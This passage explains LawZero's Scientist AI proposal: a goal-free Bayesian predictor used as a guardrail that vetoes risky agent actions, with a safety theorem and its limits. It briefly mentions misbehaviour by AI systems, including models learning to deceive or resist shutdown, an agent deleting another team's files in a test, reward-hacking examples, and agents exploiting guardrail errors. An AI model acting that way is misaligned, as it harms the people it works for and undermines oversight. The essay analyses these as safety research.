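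The design starts from three parts of agency, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates the last two with simple examples. A weighing scale has almost no affordances, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A classifier that estimates probabilities from data has no preference among outcomes, but one that artificially gives one class double weight has a preference.

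Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, but its only action is to report probabilities. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training should give it no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that removing any one of intelligence, the ability to act, or goals would prevent most ways of losing control. The design restricts the last two in case one restriction fails.

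The usual training methods don't suit a plan to train predictors instead of agents. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes directly. Imitation learning scores actions instead, but people write in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that imitates them may also learn to deceive or resist shutdown. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

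### Turning claims into evidence

The developers therefore plan to rewrite the training data, a step they call *contextualisation*. Measurements, proved theorems and the results of running programs go into the data as facts. Everything else becomes a record of what somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes a true record that Ptolemy wrote it.

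Whenever the data contain a claim, training also makes the system estimate whether the claim itself is true. A second component, the Explainer, generates other statements that might explain why somebody made the claim, such as that the person had a financial motive. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true.

Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working, and a website is three times as likely to praise it if it works. If three websites praise it independently, the odds that it works rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. If all three copied the same press release, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the probability rises to just 25%. A model that learns to continue text would receive the same praise three times in either case.

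Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the training target as a Bayesian posterior. If $D_n$ is the rewritten dataset and $P_0$ the probabilities assigned before seeing it, the predictor $Q$ should answer a question about statement $y$ in context $x$ with

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

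The prior $P_0$ gives shorter explanations more weight, as the ideal Bayesian imitator described earlier does. The posterior prediction then averages over all the theories that still fit the data. If two equally probable theories remain, and one gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the predicted chance of harm is 20%. An ordinary network might settle on the second theory and report 0%.

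### Vetoing a risky action

The predictor would guard another AI agent by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and separate software would block the action if the risk were too high. This might have helped in Gray Swan's test, where an agent deleted another team's files. Before the deletion, the predictor would have estimated the chance that somebody still needed them. If a safety rule had several plausible meanings, the software could block an action that broke any of them.

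The system would check its own answers in the same way. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that revealing this would lead to harm, so the user gets only the word "noprediction". The formal rule withholds an answer when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \;\ge\; \alpha$$

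where $H$ is the harm, $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose, and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the risk without the answer were 1%, the difference in the toxin example would be about 3.7. A threshold of 1 would allow an answer that raised the risk from 1% to just under 2.7%.

The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. A self-driving car halfway through overtaking a lorry can't do nothing, so a guarded agent needs a safe action to fall back on.

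The software should also reject questions with impossible premises. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the premise has zero probability, the ratio is 0/0. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, including one that serves a hidden goal.

### What the safety theorem proves

A real network will only approximate the posterior, and its errors might happen to serve some harmful end. Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor.

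Their argument relies on *consequence invariance*, meaning that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor learns only from a fixed dataset. Its developers can't choose among versions by how well each performs after release, although they can add later observations to the data for a new predictor. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

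Formally, this is a kind of symmetry. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and each published forecast slightly affects the direction, but left and right are otherwise mirror images. A predictor that respects the symmetry can't steer the counter to +5 from every position, because it would have to treat the two sides differently. It could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition doesn't rule out every goal. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be symmetric, but not every partly trained predictor, since those will make errors that favor one side.

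They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it with the veto raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They then group predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training. Let $C$ be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. At every step of training,

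$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors in each band can't exceed $C \times R$, and the overall probability is a weighted average of these shares.

All the difficulty lies in showing that $C$ and $R$ are small, which the theorem doesn't do. For $R$, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which might require the predictor to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

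$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

They present this figure as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the share could be far larger. A network uses the same parameters for every question, so one fault can cause thousands of errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band underrate the harm of slow manipulation in general, $R$ could be close to 1%.

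Bengio and colleagues reply that such a fault would be a rare pattern, and that training penalises answers that contradict one another. But answers can underrate a danger without contradicting one another. They also acknowledge in their appendix that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the dangerous errors hardly affect the training loss.

The argument for a small $C$ is that training has no signal that selects for dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations. But an accidental correlation was enough to teach the CoinRun agent to run past the coin. Although that agent learned by reinforcement, which Scientist AI avoids, a predictor can also learn the wrong pattern.

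### Assumptions and experiments

The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, not by what happens. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfect predictor will approve its use. The safety case also assumes that the ideal posterior with the veto would be safe over the whole period of use, but small risks might add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, and the effects were additive, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold.

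The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several predictors interacting. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation has to achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. They also prove a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C$ is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be. The proof doesn't establish how much computation is enough.

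*Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods for approximating a posterior only on narrow subjects and with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests. Researchers could ask the predictor whether a claim is true and whether people would make it, then check that it distinguishes between the two questions. They could also reword or translate questions to see whether the answers change. They could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

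The first of these tests seems the most important. Most of the certified facts in the data will come from mathematics and science, while a guardrail has to judge whether an action will hurt somebody. The rules "say what is true" and "say what reputable sources would certify" fit most of the same data. This kind of underspecification could lead a code checker to report what its human engineer would say. The developers answer that a single fact often explains many claims more simply than separate stories about each speaker would. This is a good reason to expect the model to learn the first rule on subjects with plenty of independent evidence, but a weaker one where most sources share the same mistake.

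A predictor's answers might also omit information it has learned. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the design doesn't fully solve this problem, but argues that the system's answers may omit information it has learned without contradicting it, so people can trust its confident answers. This holds only to the extent that training brings the predictor close to the posterior, and even then it may answer rare questions overconfidently.

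### Forecasts that change events

Even a predictor without goals can make performative predictions, like those of the hospital models discussed earlier. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 50% or higher, because customers panic. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would be accurate.

For each possible answer, Bengio and colleagues would ask the predictor what the probability would be if it gave that answer. They would then look for answers that remain correct after publication. If there are several, separate software would choose among them by a written rule, such as preferring the least harmful. In the bank example, the software would publish 5%. The choice still influences the outcome, but people can inspect and change the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting the predictor to answer such hypothetical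 questions accurately is an open problem.

### Building an agent from the predictor

It takes very little code to turn a good predictor into an agent. A program can list possible actions, ask how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the best one:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; Q(\text{goal achieved} \mid do(a))$$

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treated this mainly as a danger and called for both technical safeguards and regulation. Bengio now also sees it as an opportunity. He told 80,000 Hours that an agent could query the predictor for the probability that an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Bengio thinks such an agent could be highly capable without losing the safety guarantees, and that the new design need not cost more than current ones.

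An agent searching for good actions will also find the predictor's mistakes, just as it would find the errors in a written reward. Bengio replies that the predictor should also estimate how far to trust each answer, so that the system can reject actions it can't judge reliably. This will help as long as the search doesn't find cases where the predictor is confident and wrong.

The other problem is that the goal itself may be misspecified. If someone asked an honest predictor which action would score the most points in OpenAI's boat race, it should answer that circling in the lagoon would. The user could at least ask whether the boat would finish and get an honest answer. Averaging over several interpretations of a goal also helps, but only if the intended one is among them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve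 the alignment problem by itself. They say their veto doesn't need a perfect definition, but it would need a much better one for an agent that searches hard for ways around it than for a system that only answers questions.

The published theorem doesn't cover agents built from the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a subject of current research. Training the predictor on the results of its own actions would also break consequence invariance.

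### Whether it could arrive in time

Bengio expects the work to take less than a decade, because Scientist AI can use the same raw data and much of the same technology as current models. He also argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, so researchers should pursue several approaches at once. The second argument is a good reason to fund the project, but it isn't evidence that the project will succeed.

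Two of the project's requirements could slow it down. The full predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model, because such models have already learned to imitate people. A guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Someone would therefore have to train a new model that can match the best agents while developers keep improving those agents.

LawZero's interim plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails. This would be much quicker, but the safety argument wouldn't apply to a model that began by imitating people. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* adds that a guardrail will work only if AI companies choose to use it. Companies may be more willing to add one to the agents they already sell than to replace those agents with a predictor.
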